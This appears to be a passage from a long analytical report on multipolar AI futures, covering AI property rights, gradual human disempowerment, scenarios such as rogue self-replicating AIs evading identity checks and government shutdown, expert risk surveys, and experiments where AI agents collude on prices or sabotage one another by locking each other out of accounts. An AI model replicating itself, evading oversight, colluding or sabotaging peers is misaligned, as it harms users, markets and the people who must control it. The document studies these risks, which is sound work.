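Changing the law might make deals easier. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that under current law, people and AGIs would probably be stuck in a prisoner's dilemma in which each side does best by disempowering or destroying the other. They propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages. The two sides could then make many small trades, and each would lose future trades by turning violent. Assadi goes further in AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), arguing that very capable AIs would want a system of property rights anyway because it is so useful for coordination.

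Even if AIs respected one another's property, they might not respect ours. *Biological humans and the rising tide of AI* raises the question of how long property rights would protect people once keeping them alive was a poor use of resources, and notes that farming societies took land from nomads by force. The farmers had property law among themselves. Property rights would protect people only if taking human property threatened the whole property system, and it is unclear why it would if the AIs could easily tell human property from their own.

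### Losing ground without a war

People could be displaced even if nobody attacks anybody. In *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*, Raemon (2025) starts from assumptions he finds far too optimistic. He assumes that AI improves gradually, superintelligences are fairly kind, early experiments reveal a lot about later systems, defenders build something like an immune system that catches runaway AIs, and Earth begins as a protected zone. But he also assumes that no authority controls the whole process and nobody fully solves alignment.

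Raemon still expects most biological humans to die, or to die out, within 10 to 80 years, and calls 80 very unrealistic. Some might escape death by becoming digital minds, perhaps unwillingly, or by changing themselves beyond recognition. He gives three main reasons:

- Copying: digital minds can easily copy and modify themselves, so a successful type of mind can spread quickly.
- Selection: some lineages will try to grab as many resources as they can, and their descendants will inherit both the resources and the habit.
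- Expansion: once AIs have claimed everything else in the solar system and sent probes to the stars, Earth is one of the few things left to take.

A kind first generation therefore isn't enough, because its successors also have to stay kind. Raemon illustrates the temptation to take from weaker creatures with *Factorio*, a video game in which a stranded player builds factories to get off a planet. He tried hard not to harm the natives, and when the only oil he could find was in the middle of one of their colonies, he spent a long time looking for another field. Later, natives from a small encampment near one of his iron mines kept attacking him. Destroying it would have been easy and made his life much simpler. He held back, but he notes that real empires have often taken the land.

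How long displacement takes depends on how much of an advantage greed brings. Suppose greedy lineages start with 1 per cent of all resources, and their holdings grow faster than everyone else's by a fixed percentage each year.

| Extra growth per year | Years until greedy lineages hold half of all resources |
|---|---|
| 50% | 11 |
| 10% | 48 |
| 1% | 460 |
| 0.01% | 46,000 |

Raemon's figure of 10 to 80 years thus requires a growth advantage of roughly 6 to 60 per cent a year. That isn't absurd, since he expects AIs to live through centuries of change in a single year. But some researchers think that supporting humanity would take almost none of a rich AI civilisation's resources, in which case kind AIs would fall behind only very slowly. One commenter also pointed out that if a region of space can be made impregnable, people who fell behind would survive but lose the rest of the universe.

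AIs that saw this coming could also agree to stop it. Raemon accepts that such an agreement would solve the problem, but he thinks it has to come early, while AIs that care about anything valuable are still dominant. He calls his conclusion a moderately confident guess, and the argument supports about that much confidence. Its weakest step is from "some lineages will be greedy" to "nobody will be able to contain them", because he assumes that defences can contain runaway AIs in the early years.

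Hanson predicts a similar course of events but minds it much less. He thinks AIs may gradually acquire more wealth than people, who might then "no longer be at the center of running our civilization". Because AIs could copy themselves easily, competition would push their wages down to the cost of running them, and most income would go to the owners of land, energy and hardware. People could still live well if they owned such assets. Most people own little of them, so Hanson suggests insurance that would pay out from a worldwide portfolio of these assets if AI suddenly took most jobs.

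In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson argues that future AIs are our descendants rather than invading aliens. He says people pass on culture as well as DNA, and are giving AIs human tendencies such as friendship, law, curiosity and a love of music. He compares fearing AIs for their strangeness to keeping everyone on Earth because people who live in space may one day outnumber those who don't. Raemon recalls that when opponents call this kind of future horrifying, Hanson asks whether they are against anything ever changing. Raemon replies that the successors might have no inner experience, since evolution would preserve strategic thinking but not necessarily consciousness.

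Hanson is right that strangeness alone isn't a reason to object, but his comparison of AIs to children leaves out the main complaint. Parents don't usually expect their children to push them aside within a few decades, and they care whether their children are conscious. In his economic argument, Hanson also assumes that large organisations supply most AIs, test them closely, and pay for the harm the AIs do. These assumptions are much less plausible when anyone can run and modify a model in private.

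A commenter on Raemon's post defends "muddling through", or dealing with problems as they come into view instead of planning a safe path for all time. The commenter imagines someone in 1712 who sees an early steam engine and tries to ensure that everything it leads to goes well. That person could not have foreseen nuclear weapons or the internet, and a drastic plan would probably have made things worse. The commenter doesn't expect muddling through to end well, but sees no better alternative, because a central power strong enough to prevent the future Raemon describes could itself be cruel and inescapable.

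Raemon partly agrees. He admits that people might muddle their way to lasting safeguards, and that his own ideas look like muddling too, but he rejects the hope that things will turn out fine without such safeguards. The two agree that the future is dangerous with or without central control, but differ over whether people today know enough to design a safeguard that should last forever.

### Competition with no culprit

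In Raemon's story, at least some AIs are greedy, but Critch describes how people could lose control even if nobody set out to harm them. In his "production web", companies adopt AI that does the work of managers. Firms that keep people in charge fall behind, so they automate too. The automated firms trade mostly with one another, too fast for regulators to follow, and sell people excellent goods at very low prices. By the time everyone agrees that the companies no longer serve humanity, the companies are too well defended and too important to shut down. Eventually the machines use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

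Critch also tells versions of the story in which engineers are automated before managers, or banks keep up with the machines, and the ending is the same. He calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process", one that continues no matter who carries out each step. Replacing one reckless company or fixing one AI would not stop it, because competitors would fill the gap. Stopping it requires either less pressure to compete or a way for competitors to agree on limits.

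Some alignment researchers objected that the companies' AIs must be misaligned in the ordinary sense, because an AI that served its shareholders would warn them and secure food and oxygen for them. Critch answered that alignment comes in degrees. A board that wants to remain competitive tells its AI to check in less often, even though the AI warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less well. All the boards would prefer everyone to slow down, but they fail to reach an agreement. This plausibly explains how people might lose some control, but it is less convincing as an explanation of extinction, because shareholders who are running out of oxygen have every reason to agree to slow down. Another reader noted that Critch assumes markets reward efficiency very quickly, while real companies can stay inefficient for years.

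*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea from companies to whole societies. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well largely because they need people. About 60 per cent of US national income pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI does all this work better, people lose that leverage, even if they can still vote and shop. The paper compares the result to states that live on oil money and have less reason to listen to their citizens.

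Kulveit and colleagues also explain why one institution might not make up for the failure of another. If a government taxes AI companies and gives everyone an income, people come to rely on the government, which no longer depends on them. Companies, meanwhile, can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. In a milder outcome, people stay comfortable but no longer decide much. In a worse one, AIs outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities. None of this requires AIs to plot against anyone. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it.

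*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the most detailed reply, accepts that most people could lose power but doubts that everyone would. If wages vanish, income goes to the owners of capital, who are human unless AIs can own property. Politicians and company heads with truthful AI advisers would notice that they were losing control, and there are few enough of them to make a deal. The essay estimates that all humans losing power despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. It adds that a gradual problem leaves time to respond.

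The point about ownership is strong, but wide distribution weakens the rest of the reply. A few dozen leaders might agree to slow down, but thousands of independent AI owners probably couldn't. Wide ownership of AI would, however, spread the income more evenly, which makes extreme concentration of power less likely. The reply also conflicts with Salib and Goldstein's proposal to prevent war by giving AIs property rights, because it relies on AIs not owning much. Granting those rights could make peace more likely but speed up people's economic decline.

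The timing is uncertain too. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption. An interruption would give people time to adapt, but it would not restore jobs or influence they had already lost.

### The case for many powers

Even if a balance among many AIs is fragile, the alternative could be worse. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* argues that control of a single organisation with ultimate power would be so valuable that people inside it would fight over it, and the most ruthless would often win. The organisation might also be easier for a deceptive AI to fool, because fewer outsiders would be looking for faults in its AI. When one of many powers makes a mistake, the others may be able to correct it, but nobody outside a world government could correct that government. The essay adds that concentrated rule has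 often come with totalitarianism and mass killing.

In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's thought experiment, a single AGI has a 10 per cent chance of sharing our values, so 90 per cent of unipolar futures go badly from the start. If people control that AGI, the danger is instead that the controller may have terrible values. Anyone proposing to give one government or project a monopoly on advanced AI therefore has to explain who would restrain the monopolist.

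The essay also suggests ways to make a world with many powers more stable. Secure computer systems can keep their parts separate, so that breaking into one doesn't open the rest. The seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, isolates parts in this way, with mathematical proofs to support it. Personal AIs could find and negotiate mutually beneficial deals with little effort, which would help groups escape situations where self-interest leaves everyone worse off. AIs that can read each other's code might be able to check in advance that a partner will stick to an agreement.

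If code-reading worked, it would address the trust problem that makes rivals fight. But an AI would have to prove that the code it shows is the code it runs, and nobody can reliably predict how today's models will behave by reading the billions of numbers they consist of. Secure software is more mature than code-reading, but it doesn't stop germs or missiles. These ideas show only that better institutions for a world with many powers are conceivable.

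A balance among states is also different from one that includes everybody. AI Frontiers argues that releasing AGI would help criminals and rogue states more than it would help the United States and its allies, which already have excellent physicists and virologists. Most arguments for many powers work best with a moderate number of fairly responsible ones, and give much less support to a world in which every small group has a government's abilities.

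Even if a balance formed among many powerful AIs, it might not last. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* argues that rapid shifts of power between nations must eventually settle into one dominant power, several lasting ones, or catastrophe, because a nation with a decisive advantage would use it to secure its position before another nation gained one. Several powers could therefore last only if none of them ever gained such an advantage.

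### Premises on which the sides differ

| Question | Answer that makes a lasting balance less likely | Answer that makes it more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Can one hidden actor overwhelm all the others? | Yes, because a surprise attack beats any defence | No, because beating many prepared rivals at once is too hard |
| Can rivals make agreements that hold? | No, because strength is hard to measure and promises are hard to enforce | Yes, because repeated trade or inspection of code makes cheating costly |
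| How much does an AI gain by ignoring human interests? | Enough to outgrow kinder AIs within decades | So little that kinder AIs barely fall behind |
| Will people keep their wealth and political power? | No, because institutions stop needing them | Yes, because they own the capital and control the state |

These disagreements are partly independent, so an optimist can be right about one and wrong about another. For example, even perfect deterrence would not stop AIs from peacefully outgrowing people, and a single owner with an unstoppable weapon would still be a threat even if human ownership were secure.

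There is also disagreement about the alternative to a balance. Herd and Raemon believe survival eventually requires a powerful and lasting safeguard, while defenders of a balance doubt that anyone could trust the people who built it. Another disagreement is about what counts as a good outcome. Hanson could accept everything Raemon predicts about AIs taking over the running of civilisation and still call it a success, because he counts the AIs as our descendants.

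## Written scenarios and expert forecasts of the pace of change

The arguments about a balance of power contain hardly any dates, yet much depends on whether dangerous abilities spread before the defences against them are ready. Scenario writers have to supply dates. They choose assumptions about AI and the people who control it, then work out year by year what might follow.

### How people write scenarios

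*AI 2027* is a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote it by repeatedly asking "what would happen next", drawing on trends, war games and comments from experts. The group found most claims about the future frustratingly vague, so it made the scenario concrete and full of numbers, even though this meant describing only one of many possible futures.

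The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, used a more systematic method to develop the scenarios in *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), which it explains separately. The team listed 25 factors that could shape AI's future and kept nine that were fairly independent of each other. It turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether one developer is at least a year ahead of the rest, which gave 2^9 = 512 possible sets of answers. The team then threw out combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For example, it ruled out a US–China arms race without AI that can automate AI research, which removes 128 of the 512.

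The team grouped what was left into about ten stories and showed drafts to 20 outside experts. Their comments changed some endings. In the first draft, an arms race always led to open conflict, but the published version adds an ending in which the rivals stay hostile without fighting. The final set has five scenarios with two endings each.

The centre chose not to say how likely any of the scenarios are. It also left out futures in which powerful open-weight models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It didn't think these futures unlikely, but it considered misuse more relevant to policymakers. The number of scenarios that end badly therefore doesn't show how likely a bad outcome is.

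Vivid detail is also misleading because it makes a scenario easier to believe, even though each added event makes it less likely to come true. If a scenario has ten steps, and each is 80 per cent likely given the ones before it, the whole sequence has about an 11 per cent chance of happening (0.8^10). A scenario can still be useful if its details are wrong, because many similar futures may raise the same problem.

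### Scenarios in which AI escapes control

One short scenario, posted on an internet forum, begins with a small slowdown in AI progress that delays AGI until the early or mid-2030s. By then, the hardware, the know-how and many almost-as-capable systems have spread around the world. By the mid-to-late 2030s, AGI is like Bitcoin in that many people have it, governments struggle to suppress it, and nobody can withdraw it.

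In one scenario, governments first respond with bans and treaties, as they did with nuclear weapons. These fail once attacks by people and by independent AIs become routine, and people turn from preventing attacks to surviving them. The survivors form a patchwork of human and AI societies that depend on backups and constant defence, and are in some ways freer from central control than people are now. This future is presented as less likely than extinction but still worth planning for.

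Enduring attacks is a sensible aim if each attack leaves most of society working, but it doesn't help against a weapon that kills nearly everyone. The survivors in this story must therefore already meet the survival constraint, and the story doesn't explain how.

*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (Ånestrand, 2025) has AI spreading out of control much sooner. It branches from *AI 2027* in mid-2026, when a developer publishes a model that can copy itself across rented computers without human help. Some people deploy it carelessly and others release it on purpose, often with cryptocurrency to get started. By November 2026 about 100,000 of these "rogue" AIs are running. Seventy per cent try to make money, 20 per cent carry out cyberwarfare for states, 3 per cent (about 3,000) set out to do harm, and the remaining 7 per cent have assorted other goals. Governments can't remove them all without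 shutting down most data centres, so they go after the most harmful first.

In February 2027 China steals Agent-2, a much stronger model, from the leading American company. Both countries then let copies of it carry out cyberattacks autonomously. Some copies rent computers from a cloud company, where somebody extracts the weights and sells access on the dark web. Within a month, anyone with enough hardware can run Agent-2. By April there are about a million rogue AIs, so their number has doubled every six or seven weeks since November. A terrorist group starts to develop a new germ with Agent-2's help, though poor laboratory equipment delays the work for months.

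The constant crises push the United States and China to cooperate. The world ends up as two balanced "half-worlds", and superintelligent AI bound by a treaty oversees their joint expansion into the solar system. Ånestrand therefore describes how to get out of a world without central oversight rather than how to survive in one.

One reader thought that the rogue AIs would try harder to recruit human followers. Ånestrand agreed that some might, and added that Agent-2 needs so much hardware that there could never be more than a few million copies. Because of that limit, governments could still reduce the number of rogue AIs by controlling computers. Ånestrand had earlier compared several other stories of escaped AI in *What if Agent-4 breaks out?*, explicitly without judging which was the most plausible.

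### Scenarios with fewer actors

*Catastrophe through Chaos* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes a path to disaster in which at least three companies stay within six months of each other in AI development. By 2027 AI can replace a top researcher at an AI company, and superintelligence arrives six months to three years after AI starts to transform the economy. Developers can align AI well enough to make it extremely useful, but they have no reliable way to align superintelligence. Companies and governments all see the danger, but each blames others for its own haste.

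Five dangers then grow at the same time: war between states, misuse by a single actor, a company that no government can control, a country that can dominate all others, and rogue AI. Hobbhahn doesn't predict which will come first, so the scenario is more probable than one with a fixed sequence. If each danger had an independent 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 41 per cent. The scenario is also hard to test, because almost any disaster would fit it. Hobbhahn calls it his median scenario for a catastrophe, not for the future as a whole, and thinks things could also go very well.

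In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak (2026), a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, similarly expects that if the arrival of AGI goes badly, it will be a "hot mess". Many problems, none of them fatal alone, would combine as problems did before the First World War. In one example, public anger over job losses blamed on AI slows the construction of data centres. Computing power becomes scarce, and companies reserve it for their richest customers. Terrorists then use AI in a serious but not catastrophic attack, and the US government stops the public release of all new models, leaving the best AI available only to the companies that make it and to national security agencies. China stops publishing its models and starts a secret programme of its own. Eventually one side believes it has a large but temporary lead and strikes first.

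In this story, the government's attempt to limit distribution is one of the steps towards war. Barak argues more broadly that measures against one danger can worsen another. Restricting access makes misuse harder, but it also concentrates power and hides progress from outsiders. He favours narrow restrictions on specific, measured risks. His employer would gain from being allowed to keep selling its best models, but it is still plausible that restrictions could contribute to war, because secrecy makes it harder for rivals to judge each other's strength. He thinks a good outcome is more likely than not, and says the year in his title could equally be 2035 or 2040.

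### Small models on every laptop

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* arranges its five scenarios by how fast AI improves and how many actors develop it. In "Big AI", three American companies come to control about 85 per cent of the market for advanced systems. In "Diplomacy", a serious incident leads to international cooperation on safety. "Arms Race" is about rivalry between the United States and China, and "Take-off" is about AI that rapidly improves itself. Only the fifth, "Plateau", is mainly about AI that anyone can run.

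In "Plateau", developers run out of good training data and investors lose patience, so progress levels off by late 2026. Engineers keep getting better at compressing large models into small ones that run on phones and laptops without an internet connection. Volunteers adapt these small models to local languages and needs. In early 2027 the leading company stakes everything on one enormous training run, and the two endings depend on its result.

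If the run disappoints, the result is "A Bright Winter". AI shares crash and many start-ups close, but cheap open models remain and people have time to get used to them. Cybercrime rises, large organisations adopt AI defences, and nobody uses AI to make a new biological weapon.

If it succeeds, the result is "Decentralised Mayhem". Four months later another company matches the breakthrough and publishes the weights, with a new safeguard meant to prevent malicious fine-tuning. By December 2027 a research group has broken the safeguard without making the model any less capable. Hackers use uncensored copies to attack shops, logistics firms and town councils. Governments ban the open publication of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but can't take back the copies already in circulation. By 2029 the world is permanently on guard, and small firms have to pay AI companies for protection.

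The table compares these six futures.

| Scenario | Who has advanced AI | Capability | Defences | Speed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI spreads like Bitcoin | Very many people and groups | AGI | Too weak in most versions | AGI by the mid-2030s | Probably extinction; otherwise a patchwork of fortified societies |
| Ånestrand | States, firms and about a million rogue AIs | Near-human at first, superintelligent later | Weak, then organised by the great powers | Rogue AIs spread within months | Two half-worlds under a treaty |
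| Hobbhahn | At least three companies, two main states | Superintelligence by about 2030 | Unprepared | Six months to three years | Irreversible catastrophe |
| Barak, example | A few companies and two states | Secret systems beyond public models | Uncertain | Roughly a decade | One side strikes first |
| Özcan and colleagues, "A Bright Winter" | Anyone with a laptop | Useful, well short of AGI | Good in large organisations | Years | Stable and widely shared benefits |
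| Özcan and colleagues, "Decentralised Mayhem" | Anyone who downloads it | Reliable agents, good at hacking | Weak in small organisations | About two years | Costly disorder, then constant vigilance |

The outcomes in the six stories depend more on capability than on the number of actors. Both endings of "Plateau" have powerful open models, and they differ because the AI becomes a reliable agent in only one. Two of the worst outcomes involve only a few companies and states. No story in which very many actors have AGI ends comfortably unless oversight is restored, though six stories written largely as warnings can't show that such an ending is impossible.

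### What sets the pace

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the research that AI could do grows many times faster. If AI does 1 per cent as much research as people do today, and that amount grows tenfold each year, it will do 10 per cent as much after one year, the same amount after two and ten times as much after three, with most of the increase coming at the end and little warning in the early years.

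More thinking doesn't speed up everything, however. If a project spends a share w of its time waiting for things AI can't hurry, such as clinical trials, and AI makes the rest k times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / (w + (1 − w)/k)

If all work other than waiting goes 100 times as fast (k = 100), a project that spends half its time waiting goes only twice as fast. One that spends a tenth of its time waiting goes about nine times as fast, and one that spends a hundredth goes about 50 times as fast. This fits MacAskill and Moorhouse's expectation that mathematics and computer science will speed up far more than drug development or particle physics. A century of progress in a decade would be possible only if waiting took up no more than about a tenth of the time in most fields.

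To show what a much faster pace of change would be like, one thought experiment squeezes the events of 1925 to 2025 into ten years. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban Missile Crisis is over in 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that a decision made within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

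If everything sped up equally, history would take the same course in less time. But people don't think or learn ten times faster, and many institutions have fixed schedules. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a century of normal progress in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Their example is the first COVID-19 vaccine in the United States. A key meeting on its approval took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the regulator has to give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. If technology moved ten times faster, it would advance as much during a one-month delay as it now does in ten months.

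Barak points out that governments reacted quickly to COVID-19 but slowly to climate change, and he worries that AI may be more like climate change in being "diffuse, politically contested, and gradual until it is not". Open models could easily follow this pattern. Thousands of small frauds and break-ins might not provoke a response until somebody carried out a large attack.

The pace of social change also depends on how quickly different groups adopt AI. Özcan and colleagues assume in "Plateau" that businesses need years to adapt AI to their work, check its security and train their staff. Criminals can skip most of this. Barak expects AI to eventually help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity, but thinks attackers may adopt it earlier. The most dangerous period may therefore be when attackers have adopted a new capability and most defenders haven't.

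### Daily life at two speeds

"A Bright Winter" covers about four years, while the opening of Ånestrand's timeline runs only from mid-2026 to April 2027.

In the slow version, work changes task by task. Accountants use AI agents to reconcile accounts, programmers manage several coding agents, and doctors learn to check an AI's diagnosis against their own. Most people keep their jobs but do them differently. In the fast version, AIs sell their own labour, partly through a dark-web marketplace called the Black Box. Many countries make it a crime to pay them, while others welcome the extra workers. Firms that obey the ban may have to compete with foreign firms whose AI workers cost almost nothing.

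Security follows a similar pattern. In the slow version, hospitals and banks have time to install better defences, and suppliers of biological materials introduce checks. In the fast version, most attacks fail at first because the rogue AIs hack only about as well as human professionals. But they choose targets that human criminals tend to leave alone, such as disaster relief, and poor countries suffer most. Agent-2 then replaces most of the weaker AIs before defenders catch up with them.

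The slow version gives people time to learn how to spot fake videos and what AI gets wrong. In the fast version, AIs run scams, spread propaganda and invent human identities. Several hundred thousand AIs also join a few million people in a campaign for AI rights, and a fifth of the public comes to support legal rights for AIs. Voters would struggle to tell how many of a movement's supporters were human.

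In the slow version, governments use local models in public services, which keeps sensitive data out of foreign hands, and agree on voluntary rules for biological research. In the fast version, they order cloud companies to check every customer's identity. Rogue AIs evade the checks with stolen identities, hacking or paid human helpers, and officials designed most of the obstacles to stop weaker models. A rule that takes 18 months to write and enforce would take effect in time in the slow version, but in the fast version the number of rogue AIs would already have gone from zero to a million.

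### Assumptions that events have overtaken

"Plateau" has matched events least well. Progress sped up in late 2026 instead of levelling off, judging by the OpenAI figures that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analysed. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, so funding has not dried up as the scenario expected either. The scenario's agents get lost in long tasks, but Barak describes an OpenAI model that refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry with a chain of reasoning whose summary filled 125 pages. The scenario correctly foresaw that people could run capable small models at home, but frontier models have kept improving, so society has not had the pause to catch up that the scenario describes.

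The Bitcoin-like scenario begins with a small slowdown, which hasn't happened either. Faster progress leaves less time for hardware and know-how to spread before AGI exists, so the first AGI is more likely to belong to a few companies. AGI could still spread soon afterwards if others can copy it cheaply.

Some assumptions about who leads have also changed. *AI 2027* has one dominant American company. By early 2026 several companies were competing for the lead, so the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives that company two rivals only a month behind. This is closer to Hobbhahn's picture. In "Big AI", export controls hold Chinese developers back and the United States moves to restrict open models by 2027, but Z.ai published the weights of both GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 in the summer of 2026.

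Ånestrand's dates have passed without the predicted wave. There is no public evidence of anything near 100,000 rogue AIs in November 2026, although such AIs would try to hide. The missed date counts against the idea that a wave was likely as soon as models reached 2026 capabilities, but it doesn't refute the mechanism, which depends on someone releasing a model that is good enough at surviving on its own.

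Hobbhahn's timeline has been more accurate so far. He expected AI to do high-quality original research some of the time in 2026. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. His next milestone, an AI that fully replaces a top researcher in 2027, has not yet been reached.

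Some early steps of Barak's example are also visible. Political Wire reported that US voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in November 2026. The June order against Anthropic had already shown that the government could cut off access to new models, but the later steps in Barak's example would need a far broader and longer restriction.

### What 272 experts expect

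Surveys collect probabilities from many people rather than a story from one writer. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three. Experts rated only the risks they knew about from a list of 24. For each, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

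One of the 24 was "competitive dynamics", in which companies or states race to build and deploy AI, making them more likely to release unsafe systems. The 68 experts in this area gave it an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, tied with two other risks for the highest rating. They put the chance of it causing a catastrophe by 2030 at 16.6 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 12.0 to 21.6) if governments and companies carry on as they are, and at about 7 per cent with practical, cost-effective countermeasures. The experts evidently think competition can be made much safer, but the survey didn't specify the countermeasures, so they may have had different ones in mind.

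In this study, a catastrophe means more than a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to things like democracy, which is far less than the end of civilisation. COVID-19 killed many times more than a million people. If the risk stayed constant, 16.6 per cent over five years would be about 3.6 per cent a year. That is about 35 times the highest annual risk of destruction that would give civilisation a 90 per cent chance of surviving a century. Civilisation could therefore meet the survival constraint only if no more than about one in 35 of these catastrophes destroyed it, and the experts weren't asked what share would.

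The estimates may also be too high. Many participants volunteered, and people who worry about AI are probably more likely to do so. The participants were specialists in AI risk rather than forecasters with a record of accurate predictions, and specialists often give higher probabilities of extreme events. Forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at only 0.01 to 0.35 per cent, but those forecasts were for a much worse event, such as 800 million deaths. The 24 figures can't simply be added together, because one disaster could count under several of the risks.

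The study also covered "multi-agent risks", which arise when AI systems interact, for example by colluding, fighting or setting off a chain of failures. This risk is closer to a world of independently owned AI. Of the experts surveyed, 109 said they knew the subject. The study reports a chance of catastrophe above 5 per cent by 2030 for each of the 24 risks, even with countermeasures. In written comments on multi-agent risks, one expert feared that people would come to depend on millions of interacting agents and then be unable to turn them off to find out what had gone wrong. Another thought such interactions mainly make other risks worse, and that transparency and controls on each system could deal with much of the problem. Those remedies would be hard to apply to models that people run in private. The survey didn't ask for separate estimates for open and closed models.

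## Experiments with groups of AI agents and with AI-assisted novices

The experts who estimated multi-agent risks had few observations to use. Researchers have started to gather some by putting AI agents (models that act on their own over many steps) into small artificial societies without a central manager. Others have tested whether AI lets untrained people do dangerous technical work, which affects how many people could do great harm.

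### Sharing a limited resource

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes GovSim, a simulation in which five AI agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents decide privately how much to catch, then see one another's catches and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit, so the group can take 50 tons a month indefinitely. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the fishery collapses. Two other versions, with a pasture and a river, use the same arithmetic.

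GPT-4o, the best model tested, kept the resource going for 12 months in 8 of 15 runs (53.3 per cent), and most models never managed it. With only 15 runs, GPT-4o's true rate could be anywhere from about 30 to 75 per cent. Agents overused the resource 21 per cent less when they could talk. When a newcomer instructed to care only about its own profit joined a group of four, GPT-4o's survival rate fell to 33.3 per cent, though a drop of three runs could easily be chance.

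*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight newer models and let the agents write laws as short computer programs, which took effect if a majority voted for them. A law could limit catches, impose fines, share out money or expel a member. A run succeeded if it lasted 12 rounds and nobody starved. When fish were plentiful, 52.5 per cent of 40 runs succeeded without laws and 75 per cent with them. If laws made no difference, a gap this large would appear about 3.5 per cent of the time, or 21 per cent after allowing for the six comparisons Rehm made, so the evidence is encouraging but weak.

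When the lake could not feed all five agents, laws barely helped. One run in 40 succeeded with them and none without. The agents often proposed expelling somebody, but they passed only 1.6 per cent of the proposals that named who would go. Starting the group with a shared reserve of 100 units raised the success rate to 27.5 per cent, nearly always without an expulsion. Self-government worked best when there was enough for everyone, which may not be the case for rivals who fight over land or energy.

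*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied larger groups, of up to 256 agents. Three models wrote a total of 9,216 fixed strategies as programs, with instructions to be selfish in half of them and to serve the group in the other half. In one of the three games, each player has one unit and either keeps it or gives it to the group, in which case it is doubled and divided equally among all players. If everyone gives, everyone ends up with two units instead of one. But in a group of n players, a giver gets back only 2/n of the unit they gave, which is 0.5 in a group of four and about 0.03 in a group of 64.

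Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tend to copy the model and attitude of users who earned more. The table gives the total payoff after many rounds of copying, on a scale from 0 per cent (the worst possible) to 100 per cent (the best possible).

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Giving to a common pot | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster if half the group pays | 57% | 23% |
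| Harvesting a shared resource | 91% | 15% |

Some groups of four happen to contain only cooperative players, and these can do well enough for others to copy them. A group of 64 almost always includes selfish players who profit from everyone else. Wide distribution would create large groups, so this result is a bad sign. However, people usually sustain cooperation by talking, punishing each other and building reputations, and the anonymous players in these games can't do any of these.

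*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) reports that more capable models sometimes help each other less, even when they lose nothing by helping and their instructions tell them to cooperate. Tiny incentives made some of the unhelpful models cooperate.

### Collusion, conflict and collapse

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists three ways for groups of AIs to fail: miscoordination, conflict and collusion, which is cooperation at other people's expense. Collusion may be harder with more actors. In the pricing experiments of *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), three patient agents raised prices by 36 per cent, four by 11 per cent and five by 3 per cent. Mixing two different kinds of pricing algorithm prevented lasting collusion.

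In experiments reported in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of three to eight agents agreed on minimum prices by the third round if they had a private channel. Without one, they used a public list to match each other's prices to the penny. Having many agents may therefore offer little protection when they are all copies of similar models.

Breaking up a cartel doesn't always help customers either. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) describes a small pilot with GPT-6-Luna in which pairs of firms colluded in three of five markets. Replacing one firm with a new agent usually ended the collusion, but only because the new agent charged even more.

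Anthropic also found that agents can end up fighting without any hostile goal. It had three copies of a Claude model work on the same program for four hours. It told each copy to rewrite the program in a different programming language but didn't mention the other copies. The agents soon took one another for saboteurs and responded with sabotage, such as locking the others out of their accounts. Anthropic ran this 120 times per model. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of the runs ended in a truce, but most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Newer models did better overall, though some Mythos agents locked the others out before agreeing to a truce.

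Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistake at the same time. When Anthropic's agents shared a computer with limited capacity, they flooded it with requests to get their own jobs done. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. This is direct evidence that a survival model should not treat a million copies as a million independent actors.

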